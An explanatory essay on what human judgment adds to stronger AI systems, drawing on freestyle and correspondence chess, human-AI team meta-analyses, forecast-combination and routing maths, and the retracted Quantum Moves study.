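# What human intuition still contributes after AI surpasses people in a scientific field

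## What does it mean for human intuition to add value?

Human intuition is fast judgment based on patterns that a person has learned through experience and often cannot fully explain. Chess masters use it to choose which few moves to calculate, and mathematicians to choose which few ideas to pursue. Computer programs now outperform the best of these people at many of the tasks on which they formed their judgment. Whether a person working with such a program still improves the result is a separate question, and it is harder to measure than it seems.

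Chess players faced this question early. In June 2005 an online tournament let entrants use any help they liked, including engines, which are programs that play or analyse chess. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it using four engines on three ordinary computers. In the final they beat a grandmaster and a strong colleague who also had computers, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Two Hydra machines, with 16 and 32 processors and special chess hardware, had already been eliminated, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005).

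Twenty years later, the nearest equivalent is correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may consult engines freely. Its 33rd world championship final ran from November 2022 to August 2025. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, recorded 126 draws and ten wins, all ten because one player had died. Ten players share the title. For the previous final, The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reported one decisive game in 120, leaving aside forfeits and a clerical error.

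All those draws do not prove that the players contributed nothing. Everyone in the finals had engines and no engine entered alone, so the scores would look the same whether the players contributed a great deal or nothing. The 2005 result is also ambiguous, since some of the amateurs' advantage may have come from having four engines to consult. Still, that year a team of weak players with modest hardware finished ahead of far more powerful machines, and it is hard to find a comparable result now.

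### Intuition as recognition

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein both studied expert judgment, Kahneman focusing on its errors and Klein on its successes. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together, but they mostly agreed. Both accept Herbert Simon's 1992 definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." Simon, a pioneer of research on human problem-solving, explained that a cue in the situation brings up information from memory, and that information supplies the answer.

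Much of the evidence on human intuition comes from chess. By one estimate, a master learns to recognize 50,000 to 100,000 patterns over about a decade of serious play, and can think of a good move without searching through every possibility. In *Intuition in chess*, 63 players ranging from candidate masters to world-class grandmasters evaluated positions after a brief look, and playing skill accounted for 44% of the variance in their errors.

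If intuition is recognition, a program can have it too, and one that has processed enough positions can store more patterns than a person. But another of Kahneman and Klein's examples shows that people can recognize patterns missing from a program's training data. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not say how. Interviewers drew out the cues by asking about particular incidents, and some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A program trained only on that literature would have missed those cues.

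Kahneman and Klein give two conditions for trusting such a judgment. The environment must be regular, with stable links between what a person can observe and what happens next, and the person must have had prolonged practice in it with quick, unequivocal feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, but stock pickers do not, because any valid public cue would already have moved the price. Feedback can also mislead. One early twentieth-century physician checked his hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, which spread the disease and made the hunches come true.

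The conditions deliberately leave out confidence, because people feel sure when their information is consistent, even if it is weak, and they have no inner signal that distinguishes a skilled intuition from a bad one. Skill also varies between tasks within the same profession, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". For example, an auditor may be good at judging accounts receivable and poor at spotting fraud. Similarly, a mathematician's thirty years of proving theorems doesn't show that their intuition is reliable when they switch to checking a machine's proofs.

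Neither condition concerns how the person compares with a machine. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared clinicians' judgments with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, the clinicians in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. Kahneman and Klein argue that algorithms have the advantage when cues are too weak for people to use consistently, or when the environment is so predictable that people lose only through lapses of attention. Their 2009 paper does not discuss cases like modern chess, where the environment is regular and the players are skilled and attentive, but the engines are still better. A player's intuition can deserve trust there and still add nothing to the engine's judgment.

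### Three comparisons

A person adds value only if the person and the machine together do better than the machine alone with the same time and computing power. People arguing about whether humans still matter in a field often confuse this comparison with two others. Comparing the person with the machine shows which is stronger, and comparing the team with the person alone shows whether the machine helps the person.

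People can still improve a machine's results after it has matched or surpassed them. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, so by then the strongest machine was at least a match for the strongest human. Yet Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and international chess master, found that human-computer teams in tournaments from 2005 to 2008 made better moves than computers alone, as he said in the Los Angeles Times' *A top expert on chess cheating explains how AI has transformed human play* (2022). However, the figures in the University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* show the teams clearly ahead on only one of three measures of move quality.

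A pair of experiments makes the arithmetic plain. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe a study in which participants saw a case and an AI prediction for it, and then decided. In one task they had to detect fake hotel reviews: people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. In another they classified pictures of birds: people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%. Write P(H) for the human's score, P(A) for the AI's and P(H+A) for the team's. The differences, in percentage points, are these:

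| Comparison | Difference | Hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human against machine | P(H) − P(A) | −18 | +8 |
| Team against human | P(H+A) − P(H) | +14 | +9 |
| Team against machine | P(H+A) − P(A) | −4 | +17 |

On hotel reviews, people working with the AI scored 14 points higher than people alone but 4 points lower than the AI alone. The AI's makers could truthfully advertise the 14-point improvement.

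*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, uses "human augmentation" for the team's gain over the human alone and "synergy" for its gain over the better of the two, P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) calls the team's gain over the machine "AI augmentation". Once the machine is the stronger partner, max{P(H), P(A)} is P(A), so synergy equals added value, and this is the quantity to look for in a field that machines have overtaken.

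Teams of people and AI usually do worse than the better partner working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, expressing each as a standardized difference, roughly a number of standard deviations. Teams beat people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of the better partner. Where the AI was the better partner, the shortfall was 0.54. In *AutoAnalysis*, a later automated review of experiments with generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a shortfall of 0.35 against the better partner. The gain rests on 1,955 results and the shortfall on only 171, because few experimenters had measured the AI by itself. More than nine in ten of the results therefore cannot show whether the people added anything.

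These averages cover experiments that varied widely. In the 2024 collection, most tasks involved choosing from a fixed list, the human nearly always made the final decision, and only three experiments assigned separate parts of the job to the person and the machine in advance. So the averages describe what tends to happen when a person makes the final decision over a stronger machine and the work isn't divided between them. They are much weaker evidence about a scientist who spends months on one problem with an AI system.

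The condition about equal time and computing power is easy to overlook. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd correspondence championship, spent thousands of hours trying to win one game, which he drew. If he had won that game, nobody could have told how much he had contributed without knowing what his engines would have found by themselves in the same hours.

### Superhuman at what?

"Superhuman" means better than the best unaided people at a stated task, by a stated measure. In chess and Go, the task is to win games, and the measure is the score. Hassabis (2026) recounts in *From games to biology and beyond* how DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned Go, chess and shogi from the rules alone.

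Elsewhere the tasks are harder to define. AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and its makers have published predictions for about 200 million of them. In the online game Foldit, volunteers look for stable shapes by folding protein chains on screen. In a similar game, Eterna, volunteers design RNA molecules that should fold into a given shape, and laboratories synthesize and test some of the designs. Predicting the shape of an existing protein is a different task from designing a new one, and a program can be far better than people at prediction while it is still unsettled which is better at design.

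Mathematicians have an unusually strict measure in formal proofs, which are written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to produce such proofs. The check establishes that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement means what people take it to mean.

Even in chess, a superhuman evaluation of a position can fail to predict who will win a game between people. An engine scores a position with one number, which describes how the game stands if both sides play like engines. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) examined how human games ended from opening positions that a strong engine scores as level. Some of these positions favoured one side too consistently for chance to be a plausible explanation. This does not mean that a grandmaster would predict those results better than a suitably trained program.

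### Six kinds of contribution

*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* describes how, as a machine pulls ahead of a person on a particular decision, the person has fewer chances to improve the machine's choice but can still make it worse. The person may still be useful elsewhere in the work, such as in setting the objective or interpreting the result. So it helps to consider separately each of the six kinds of contribution that recur across games and science.

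1. Producing candidate solutions. In 2017 Edwards beat the Russian correspondence champion with a twelfth move that engines had missed because at low depth it seemed to lose a piece, as Edwards (2023) relates in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*.
2. Choosing among the machine's candidates. Cramton and Stephen had four engines running in 2005 and one move to play.
3. Supplying data and posing problems. AlphaGo first learned from games between human experts, and people invented Go.
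4. Finding the machine's faults. In another game Edwards rejected the castling move that engines of the time favoured, having seen that it led to an ending a pawn up but fully drawn.
5. Understanding and explaining results. Researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four elite grandmasters, whose play improved.
6. Deciding what is worth wanting. The organizers of the Top Chess Engine Championship start games from risky, unbalanced openings because they would rather not watch engines draw.

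Not all of this is intuition. Edwards had prepared both of his moves well before the games, and patient research probably mattered as much as any sudden recognition. People may also stop being needed for the things on the list. Edwards dates both wins to the period before neural-network engines, and says that winning has since become very difficult. Human games were no longer needed as training data once AlphaGo Zero had learned Go from random play. But Hassabis wrote in March 2026 that true invention would mean creating a game as deep as Go, and treated that as still to come.

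Comparing a human-machine team with the machine alone works well for judging how much people add by proposing candidates, making choices and finding faults, since each affects the quality of the final answer. It works badly for understanding. If the aim is for a grandmaster to learn something, the machine has no score to beat, and the natural test is what the grandmaster can do afterwards that they couldn't do before. Deciding what is worth wanting comes before any comparison, because it determines what the comparison measures.

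Scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks where the systems are more capable, draws on several of these contributions. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that a scientific team of people and AI must decide when human review is necessary and when a physical experiment should settle conflicting conclusions, so that the person's role is more than ceremonial. An overseer need not produce better answers than the system, but must notice which of its answers to reject. Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to this skill as they do to any other. If the system's errors are rare and come to light years later, the overseer gets little of the feedback needed to develop a reliable sense of when something is wrong. Kahneman and Klein also cite evidence that human operators become more passive and less vigilant when algorithms are in charge.

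## When can a weaker human improve a stronger machine?

A person who is worse than a machine at a task can still improve its results if the two make different mistakes and each answer gets the right amount of influence. The right amount depends on how the team combines the answers. It can average them or use routing, which means choosing either the human's answer or the machine's in each case. Both methods are simple enough to analyze exactly.

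### Averaging two estimates

Suppose an AI and a person each estimate how many passengers an airline will carry next month. Both are unbiased, meaning that neither tends to guess too high or too low. The AI's errors have a standard deviation of σ_A, and the person's have a larger one, σ_H, because the person is the weaker forecaster. The correlation between their errors is ρ. If ρ is close to 1, the person is nearly always wrong in the same direction as the AI, while if ρ is 0, knowing one error gives no clue to the other.

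If the team gives the person's estimate a weight of w and the AI's a weight of 1 − w, the variance of the combined error (its standard deviation squared) is

V(w) = (1 − w)²σ_A² + w²σ_H² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ_Aσ_H

Setting the derivative to zero gives the weight that makes this variance as small as possible:

w = (σ_A² − ρσ_Aσ_H) / (σ_A² + σ_H² − 2ρσ_Aσ_H)

The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two estimates, so it is positive unless they agree every time. The numerator is positive only if ρ is below σ_A/σ_H. A person whose errors are spread twice as widely as the AI's should therefore get some weight if the correlation is below 0.5, and none if it is exactly 0.5.

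This way of combining forecasts goes back to Bates and Granger (1969), who used past errors to weight two sets of airline passenger forecasts. The combined forecasts could have a lower mean-square error than either set alone. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) credits them and D. J. Reid, who worked on the problem at about the same time, with the first general model for combining forecasts optimally. The same algebra applies whether a forecast comes from a person or a program.

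Some numbers show how quickly the benefit shrinks. Let σ_A be 1 and ρ be 0.2, so that the errors are only weakly related:

| Spread of the person's errors (σ_H) | Best weight on the person | Change in error variance at the best weight | Change in error variance at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.26 | −18% | −4% |
| 3 | 0.05 | −2% | +180% |
| 5 | 0 | none | +600% |

A person who is 1.5 times as noisy as the AI is a valuable partner, and even a plain average of the two estimates does slightly better than the AI alone. If the person is three times as noisy, they are almost useless, and a plain average has nearly three times the AI's variance. Because V(w) is a parabola, the team does worse than the AI alone if the person's weight is more than twice the best one. For σ_H = 3 that limit is about 0.09, so even a weight of 0.1 does harm.

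When ρ is above σ_A/σ_H, the formula gives the person's estimate a negative weight. With σ_A = 1, σ_H = 3 and ρ = 0.6, the best weight is −0.125, and the variance is 10% lower than the AI's alone. The person tends to make the AI's mistakes in exaggerated form, so moving the AI's estimate away from theirs cancels part of the shared error. This person technically adds value, but few teams would know the correlation well enough to risk using a negative weight.

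Teams have to estimate σ_A, σ_H and ρ from past cases, and with few cases the estimates are poor. The estimates also go out of date when the AI improves. Suppose a new version halves the AI's errors while σ_H stays at 1.5 and ρ at 0.2. The person's best weight drops from 0.26 to about 0.05. A team that kept the old weight would have 40% more error variance than the new AI alone.

### Combining labels

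Many judgments are choices between labels, such as "cat" or "bear", which nobody can average. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) worked out what happens when such judgments are combined, and tested it. They distorted 1,200 photographs with four levels of visual noise and asked 145 people to sort them into 16 categories and rate their confidence in each answer as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks classified the same pictures. A statistical model then combined the answers of a person and a network, of two people, or of two networks. The model weighted the answers, so the people did not have to decide how far to trust the networks.

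Steyvers and colleagues estimated that a person's judgments and a network's were less correlated (about 0.4) than those of two people (about 0.7) or two networks (0.65 to 0.75). As a result, a person could be a better partner for a network than a second network, even when both networks were more accurate than the person. This happened only when the difference in accuracy fell within a fairly narrow range.

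Their formula shows how narrow this range is. If k is the person's ability to tell right labels from wrong ones, as a fraction of the network's, then the person deserves positive weight beside a single network only when k is greater than the correlation between them. This is the averaging condition again, with k in place of σ_A/σ_H. Steyvers and colleagues drew their predicted band using correlations of 0.33 for a mixed pair and 0.71 for two networks. At those values, k has to exceed 0.33 for the person to be worth including, and about 0.72 for the person to be worth more than a second network.

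Steyvers and colleagues define complementarity by the harder comparison: a human paired with a network must beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks. This comparison is also more relevant here, because a machine given the same resources as the team can usually run a second program, as Cramton and Stephen did in 2005 when they consulted four engines.

Confidence ratings helped too. On the noisiest images, mixed pairs were right 74.8% of the time when the model used both partners' confidence and allowed for the labels each tended to confuse, compared with 63.6% when it used only their labels. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024), which concerns people and large language models, gives two conditions for a team to beat its members: the members must make different errors, and they must be more accurate when they are more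 confident. People met the second condition when classifying pictures of everyday objects, which they have practised all their lives. Kahneman and Klein's warning about confidence suggests that experts may not meet it when they judge something unfamiliar.

Doctors and AI systems seem to make different errors, which makes it useful to combine their diagnoses. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that pooled human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than doctors alone or AI systems alone, because their systematically different errors cancelled out. The best results came from pooling several people with several AI systems, so those results do not show how much a single doctor would add.

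### Routing

With routing, the team uses only one partner's answer in each case. It needs a signal that the machine may be wrong so it can hand those cases to the person.

Take an AI that is right 90% of the time and a person who is right on 60% of any set of cases. In 1,000 cases the AI makes 100 mistakes. Suppose a flag catches half of them, but also goes off on some of the 900 cases that the AI got right. The outcome depends on how many false alarms there are:

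| Per 1,000 cases | Flag goes off on 10% of correct answers | Flag goes off on 5% of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI mistakes flagged | 50 | 50 |
| Correct AI answers flagged | 90 | 45 |
| Cases handed to the person | 140 | 95 |
| Person's correct answers on those cases | 84 | 57 |
| AI's correct answers on those cases | 90 | 45 |
| Change in the team's accuracy | −0.6 points | +1.2 points |

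The person's skill, the AI's skill and the number of mistakes the flag catches are the same in both columns. Halving the false alarms is enough to turn a loss into a gain.

Deferring to the person helps only if they are more accurate than the AI on the flagged cases. For this pair, the flag has to go off at least six times as often on the AI's mistakes as on its correct answers. Six is the AI's odds of being right, 9 to 1, divided by the person's, 1.5 to 1. The ratio is five in the table's losing column and ten in its winning column. If the AI improves to 99% and the person does not improve, the required ratio rises to 66. So a flag that helped with last year's model may do harm with this year's, even if it spots errors just as well.

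The example assumes that the person is right on 60% of any set of cases, which is optimistic because cases that confuse an AI are often hard for people too. With the better flag, handing cases to the person helps only if they are right on more than about 47% of them. At 45%, the team's accuracy falls by about 0.2 points. Correlated errors therefore reduce the benefit of routing, as they do with averaging, but they need not eliminate it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) raised accuracy on a fact-checking task from 87.7% to 89.3% by giving people only the items on which a stronger AI was unsure.

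A person's intuition can also flag a machine's answer for checking. Someone who senses that the answer is odd may not have a better one, but can ask for a longer search or a laboratory test. If that check is right on 90% of the flagged cases, the required ratio falls from 6 to 1, and any flag better than chance improves the results. The check takes time or money, though, so a fair comparison would give the machine the same budget to recheck answers it chose itself.

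### What happens when people do the combining

In theory, adding a person never has to make a machine's results worse, because the team can give the person's judgment zero weight or send the person no cases. If a team does worse than its AI alone, it must have given the person too much influence or given it in the wrong cases.

In experiments, adding a weaker human to a stronger AI often makes the results worse. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covered 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, human-AI teams scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better partner working alone, but the result depended on which partner was better. Teams scored 0.54 below the AI when it was better, and 0.46 above the human when the human was better.

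Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own opinion and when to trust the AI's. That would explain the contrast between the bird pictures and the hotel reviews. But the experiments are equally consistent with the explanation that teams do well whenever the stronger partner makes the final decision, since hardly any of them let the AI make it.

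In the three experiments that divided the task in advance, teams beat the better partner by 0.22 on average, but with only four results, the true effect could easily be zero. Most experimenters instead showed people the AI's confidence or an explanation to help them judge its answers. Neither made a significant difference on average. The result for confidence is a little surprising, because deciding whose answer to use requires knowing how confident the AI is, and Steyvers and colleagues' statistical model used that information effectively. People may be worse than a formula at using a confidence score to decide how much to trust an answer.

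One reason may be that people misjudge how much an AI's opinion overlaps with their own. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, a theoretical paper, divides the effect of AI advice into the information it adds to what the person already knows and the distortion from how the person uses it. If the person and the AI rely on the same evidence, but the person treats the AI's agreement as independent confirmation, the person will become too sure of any mistake they share. This is equivalent to underestimating ρ in the averaging formula.

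The results also depended on the kind of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, teams fell 0.27 short of the better partner. When they created something open-ended, such as text or an image, teams came out 0.19 ahead. The second figure is based on 34 results and is not reliably different from zero, but the difference between the two figures is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues attribute this difference to creative work having both parts that need human insight and routine parts that an AI can fill in. If they are right, teams may do better on scientific work that divides up this way than the averages suggest.

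*AutoAnalysis*, a 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, used AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Its estimate of how far human-AI teams fall short of the better partner rests on 54 experiments, and leaving out eight unusual ones reduces it from 0.35 to 0.20. Teams did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task, as the earlier collection had hinted. But the review tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues call for controlled experiments to test whether dividing the work helps.

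Choosing the better partner after seeing the scores also makes the standard slightly too hard to meet, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck. This bias is largest when the partners are nearly equal, and it is unlikely to explain the whole 0.54 shortfall in experiments where the AI was better.

### Quantum Moves and the weak baseline

All these comparisons assume that the machine working alone performs as well as it should. In a well-known case, it did not. *Exploring the Quantum Speed Limit with Computer Games* (Sørensen, Pedersen and colleagues, 2015; published in *Nature* in 2016) describes Quantum Moves, a game in which players moved a simulated atom with an optical tweezer, a focused laser beam that can hold an atom in place. On screen the atom looked like liquid in a well, and players had to fetch it and carry it quickly to a target without spilling it.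 The score, called fidelity, ran from 0 to 1 and measured how closely the atom's final quantum state matched the intended one. The less time players had, the harder it was to score well.

Sørensen and colleagues reported that players succeeded where purely numerical optimization failed. They then used the players' solutions as starting points for an algorithm, which refined them into much better ones. This looked like an excellent example of human intuition adding value, because people found the general shape of a solution and the computer perfected it. Science News' *Gamers outperform computer at quantum task* quoted a physicist outside the project calling the result "mind-blowing".

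The physicist Dries Sels doubted that the problem was so hard for computers. In *Can math beat gamers in Quantum Moves?* (Sels, 2017), he tried one of the simplest methods available. The program divides the journey into short time steps and picks a random tweezer position for each. It then visits the steps in random order, tries every allowed position at that step while holding the others fixed, and keeps the best. It repeats this until no single change helps. One pass took a few seconds on a laptop. The method found very good solutions in a few thousand trials, while the best algorithm in the *Nature* paper had used 740 million. In one difficult setting, runs from 100 random starts all ended with nearly the same fidelity, so the result did not depend on a lucky start.

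Sels also derived a good solution from physics by calculating how hard the tweezer could accelerate before the atom escaped. This solution beat nearly all the players. The calculation suggests why people had been good at the game. Over such short times the atom behaves almost like an ordinary object, and the best strategy is close to the intuitive one of moving fast without spilling, though a basic program could succeed without that intuition.

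Allan Grønlund, a computer scientist at Aarhus University, where the game's creators also worked, checked these results. *Algorithms Clearly Beat Gamers at Quantum Moves* (Grønlund, 2019) found that several standard methods, started from random points, beat every player. One was an ordinary version of the method that had performed so badly in the *Nature* paper. Mølmer and Sherson, who had co-written the *Nature* paper, replied in *(Of course) algorithms beat gamers at solving quantum control problems* (2019) that their article had never presented the players' solutions as arbitrarily accurate. They withdrew the reply that December.

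By then Grønlund had obtained the original code and found that the discrepancy came from a wrong sign in one formula (Grønlund, 2020, *Explaining the poor performance of the KASS algorithm implementation*). When the algorithm adjusted the strength of the tweezer, it looked for the worst setting instead of the best, and gradually switched off the beam that was supposed to carry the atom. The team had run it from 1,961 starting points, for about six hours each. With only the sign corrected, it beat all the players' solutions.

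*Nature* retracted the paper at its authors' request on 22 July 2020. ScienceAtHome's *A mistake in numerical codes causes retraction of our Nature paper* explains that the team had compared the players with a "severely handicapped algorithm". In the team's corrected comparison, the purely numerical approach did roughly as well as the combined efforts of players and computer. Grønlund's stronger finding is compatible with this result because it concerned the players' solutions before the computer had refined them.

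The error stayed in print for more than three years, even though running a second standard algorithm or plotting the first one's output would have exposed it. The team had tried other numerical methods but judged its faulty one the most successful. The huge amount of computing time also made the baseline look thorough. The conclusion was attractive too, and the press repeated it widely. Testing a claim that people add value in a field requires comparing them with at least one strong automated method, preferably built by someone who hopes the claim is false.

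In *Crowdsourcing human common sense for quantum control*, Jensen, Gajdacz and colleagues (2020) tried again with new code and a second version of the game. They tested three tasks, using several algorithms that started from either players' attempts or random ones. On the original task, Sels's method again found the best strategy without players' help. On the second, a standard algorithm reached the best solution from both players' attempts and random ones. On the third and hardest, players' attempts worked better for some durations and random ones for others, and Jensen and colleagues doubted that anyone had found the true optimum. Refining players' attempts on a computer cluster was the only method that came close to the best results on all three tasks.

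That leaves the players a modest role as a source of reliable starting points, but their success in that role may owe little to intuition. Players' paths are smooth because a hand can move a cursor only so fast, whereas the random starts jumped about wildly. Jensen and colleagues tested this explanation on the original task by giving the algorithm random paths made of a few flat segments. These led to the better strategy at most about 3.5% of the time, compared with about 13% for players' paths. However, both good strategies consist largely of sloping straight lines, and Jensen and colleagues expected that random paths built from a few such lines would probably lead to the better one too.

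## What happened to the human half of chess teams?

Garry Kasparov introduced Advanced Chess in León, Spain, in June 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue. He played six games against Veselin Topalov, another leading grandmaster. Each player had an hour per game and a computer. In four games the computer ran the engine Fritz 5, and in the other two it supplied only a database of past games. Kasparov wanted to see chess without blunders, in which the engine did the calculating and the players supplied the strategy. Both men had the same help and no engine played alone, so the 3–3 result could not show whether either man played better with Fritz than Fritz would have played by itself.

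The freestyle tournaments came closer to a test because they admitted people, engines and centaurs (teams of both). Eight were held between 2005 and 2008, called the PAL/CSS tournaments after their sponsor in Abu Dhabi and a German computer chess magazine. Two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first under the name ZackS. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) describes centaurs as consistently finishing first in the series, even though the engines of the time were already superhuman.

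Kasparov later wrote of the ZackS result that a weak player with a machine and a good process had proved superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, to a strong player with a machine and a worse process. Some evidence supports his point about weak players. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch compared people's results in ordinary tournaments with their results as centaurs and, according to Shoresh and Loewenstein, found no correspondence between the two.

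But "process" could mean many things. Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the engine Rybka, won two of the eight tournaments, and he presumably knew better than anyone where his program made mistakes. An entry built around the Hydra machine won the second tournament, so hardware still mattered. Part of a good process could also be written into a program, such as running several engines and analyzing positions more deeply where they disagree. If that was what ZackS did well, we can learn little about human intuition in chess from their win.

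### Scoring the teams against a later engine

Kenneth Regan checked the teams' play move by move. His study, on the University at Buffalo website, has 4,374 data points, each covering one entrant's moves in an event or in a ten-game slice of a long match. Regan used Stockfish 4, an engine released in 2013, to analyse the positions to a fixed depth, usually in under 20 seconds. He calculated how often each entrant played Stockfish's first choice and how much worse the entrant's moves were on average than that choice, by Stockfish's evaluation. He reported this average error both raw and scaled to allow for the larger errors players make when one side is ahead.

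Regan compared 850 performances by freestyle entrants with 849 by engines playing alone, all from 2005 to 2008. If the two groups had been equally good, each would have taken about half of the top 100 places. The freestyle entrants took 85 of those places when ranked by agreement with Stockfish, but slightly fewer than half when ranked by either of the two measures of average error.

These results are compatible. Suppose a team plays Stockfish's first choice 60% of the time and loses 0.1 pawns on each of its other moves. Its average error is 0.04 pawns. An engine that plays Stockfish's first choice only 55% of the time, but loses just 0.08 pawns on each of its other moves, has an average error of 0.036 pawns. The team agrees with Stockfish more often even though its average error is slightly larger.

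Average error is closer than agreement to what a chess player cares about, because agreement treats a move a hundredth of a pawn worse than Stockfish's top move the same as a blunder. Agreement also rewards similarity to the engine used as the judge. Regan used Rybka 3 in an earlier version of the study and changed to Stockfish because many of the teams had been consulting earlier versions of Rybka. That removes the most obvious bias, but a team that consults several engines and plays the most commonly recommended move will probably still agree more often with another engine, whether or not anyone on the team understands chess.

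The engine used to judge the moves can also be wrong. Regan compares his method to a net that catches only the larger particles in water but can still show which of two lakes has more of them. That is a fair defence of averages over thousands of moves, but it does not cover the rare move where a person has seen further than the engines. A later engine searching for 20 seconds may well mark that move as a mistake.

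The two groups also had different amounts of time. Freestyle players had between 60 and 90 minutes for a game, plus 15 to 30 seconds a move. Many of the engine games came from test matches with two hours for the first 40 moves, and those matches are why the engines did so well on average error. Nearly matching the engines with less time is a respectable result for the teams. The figures are consistent with people having added something in those years, but they cannot separate a player's judgment from the benefit of a second engine.

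Any lead the teams had did not last. At the Ultimate Challenge, a large freestyle event in 2017, an engine playing alone finished first and the best human-engine team came third. A competitor who posts as Ozymandias recalled in *Draws are getting cheaper, are 15W enough?* that the top 20 entrants lost only a couple of games legitimately, so more than 99% of the games among them were draws.

### Where correspondence players looked further

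Correspondence players had more time to contribute. At the world championship level, the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) gives them and their engines 50 days for every ten moves. Wolff Morrow, a former US correspondence champion, described the work to Nastasio in *Talking modern correspondence chess* (2018). Morrow sorted the possible moves by type, such as pawn moves or knight moves, and made the engine examine moves that neither Morrow nor the engine had considered. Morrow thought a player who only copied the engine could reach a decent rating but not the top. Morrow had used the same computer since 2008.

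Jon Edwards, the 32nd world champion, works in much the same way. His twelfth move in a 2017 win against the Russian champion, Evgeny Lobanov, shows what a person could add. Edwards moved a bishop to a square where it aimed at the pawns around Black's king. Engines rejected the move because Black could then trap a white knight at the edge of the board, but they had not analysed the following moves deeply enough. White lets the knight go and gives up the bishop for a pawn beside the king, and the attack wins by force. When Edwards had the engine analyse the later position, it confirmed the win.

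Edwards had published a book about this bishop sacrifice six years earlier, and his use of it here is one of the clearest examples in chess of Simon's "recognition". Because he knew the pattern, he could direct the engine back to a line it had dismissed too early and have it check the moves. He could do this without calculating better than the engine.

The example has some weaknesses as evidence. Edwards's two accounts differ on how badly the engines misjudged the move. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, the move looks bad "at low depth", while in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023), the computer's evaluation stays the same for days. He also attributes the win partly to Russian players' lack of powerful computers. His own two servers could together evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second. He denies that the best computers simply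 prevailed, but a single game can't separate the effect of his idea from that of his hardware.

Edwards thought engines were weakest at long-term planning in fixed pawn structures, where the pawns are locked and both sides manoeuvre behind them. Engines give dozens of moves almost the same score in these positions, and choosing the one that scores a hundredth of a pawn higher doesn't produce a long-term plan. His game against Sergey Osipov in the 32nd final is an example.

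Edwards chose an opening that would lock the pawns and that Osipov had handled inaccurately before. By move 27 the structure was settled, and Edwards had a four-step plan. He would first tempt Black to advance the pawn on the left-hand edge of the board by one square, then force the pawn next to it forward three squares, one at a time. With Black's pawns out of the way, he expected to line up his rooks on the other side of the board and break through.

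Osipov advanced the first pawn within two moves. Edwards needed 37 moves of manoeuvring to force the second pawn's first advance. He believed he could force the next advance too, but it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is a draw under the rules. He tried another way to break through, and the game was drawn after 119 moves.

The plan was certainly human, and probably no engine of the time would have proposed it. It is harder to say whether the plan was good, because nobody saw its last two steps and the evidence that they would have worked is Edwards's opinion. Edwards writes that in his games with Black he let the computer find the draw. So even by his account, the human was needed for winning and much less for avoiding defeat.

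### The wins run out

Wins became scarce in ICCF world championship finals. In the final that began in 2009, Marjan Šemrl took the title with six wins and ten draws (*WC24/final, World Championship 24 Final*). In the final that began in 2015, even the last-placed player lost only three of 16 games (*WC29/final, World Championship 29 Final*).

| Final | Began | Best score | Wins by each leader |
|---|---|---|---|
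| 24th | 2009 | 11 out of 16 | 6 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 9 out of 16 (four players) | 2 |
| 33rd | 2022 | 8½ out of 16 (ten players) | 1, because an opponent died |
| 34th | 2024 | unfinished | none by August 2026 |

Even the two wins that each leader had in the 32nd final exaggerate how far they outplayed their opponents. *32nd iccf wc statistics* lists 17 decisive games out of 136, and Steffen Bock lost 13 of them. A poster in *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* checked a couple of Bock's losses with Stockfish and found the final positions even, so it seems unlikely that his opponents had outplayed him in those games. Each of the four leaders beat Bock and one other player. Edwards won the title on a tie-break, by 68.25 points to 68, and one of his two wins resulted from a clerical error.

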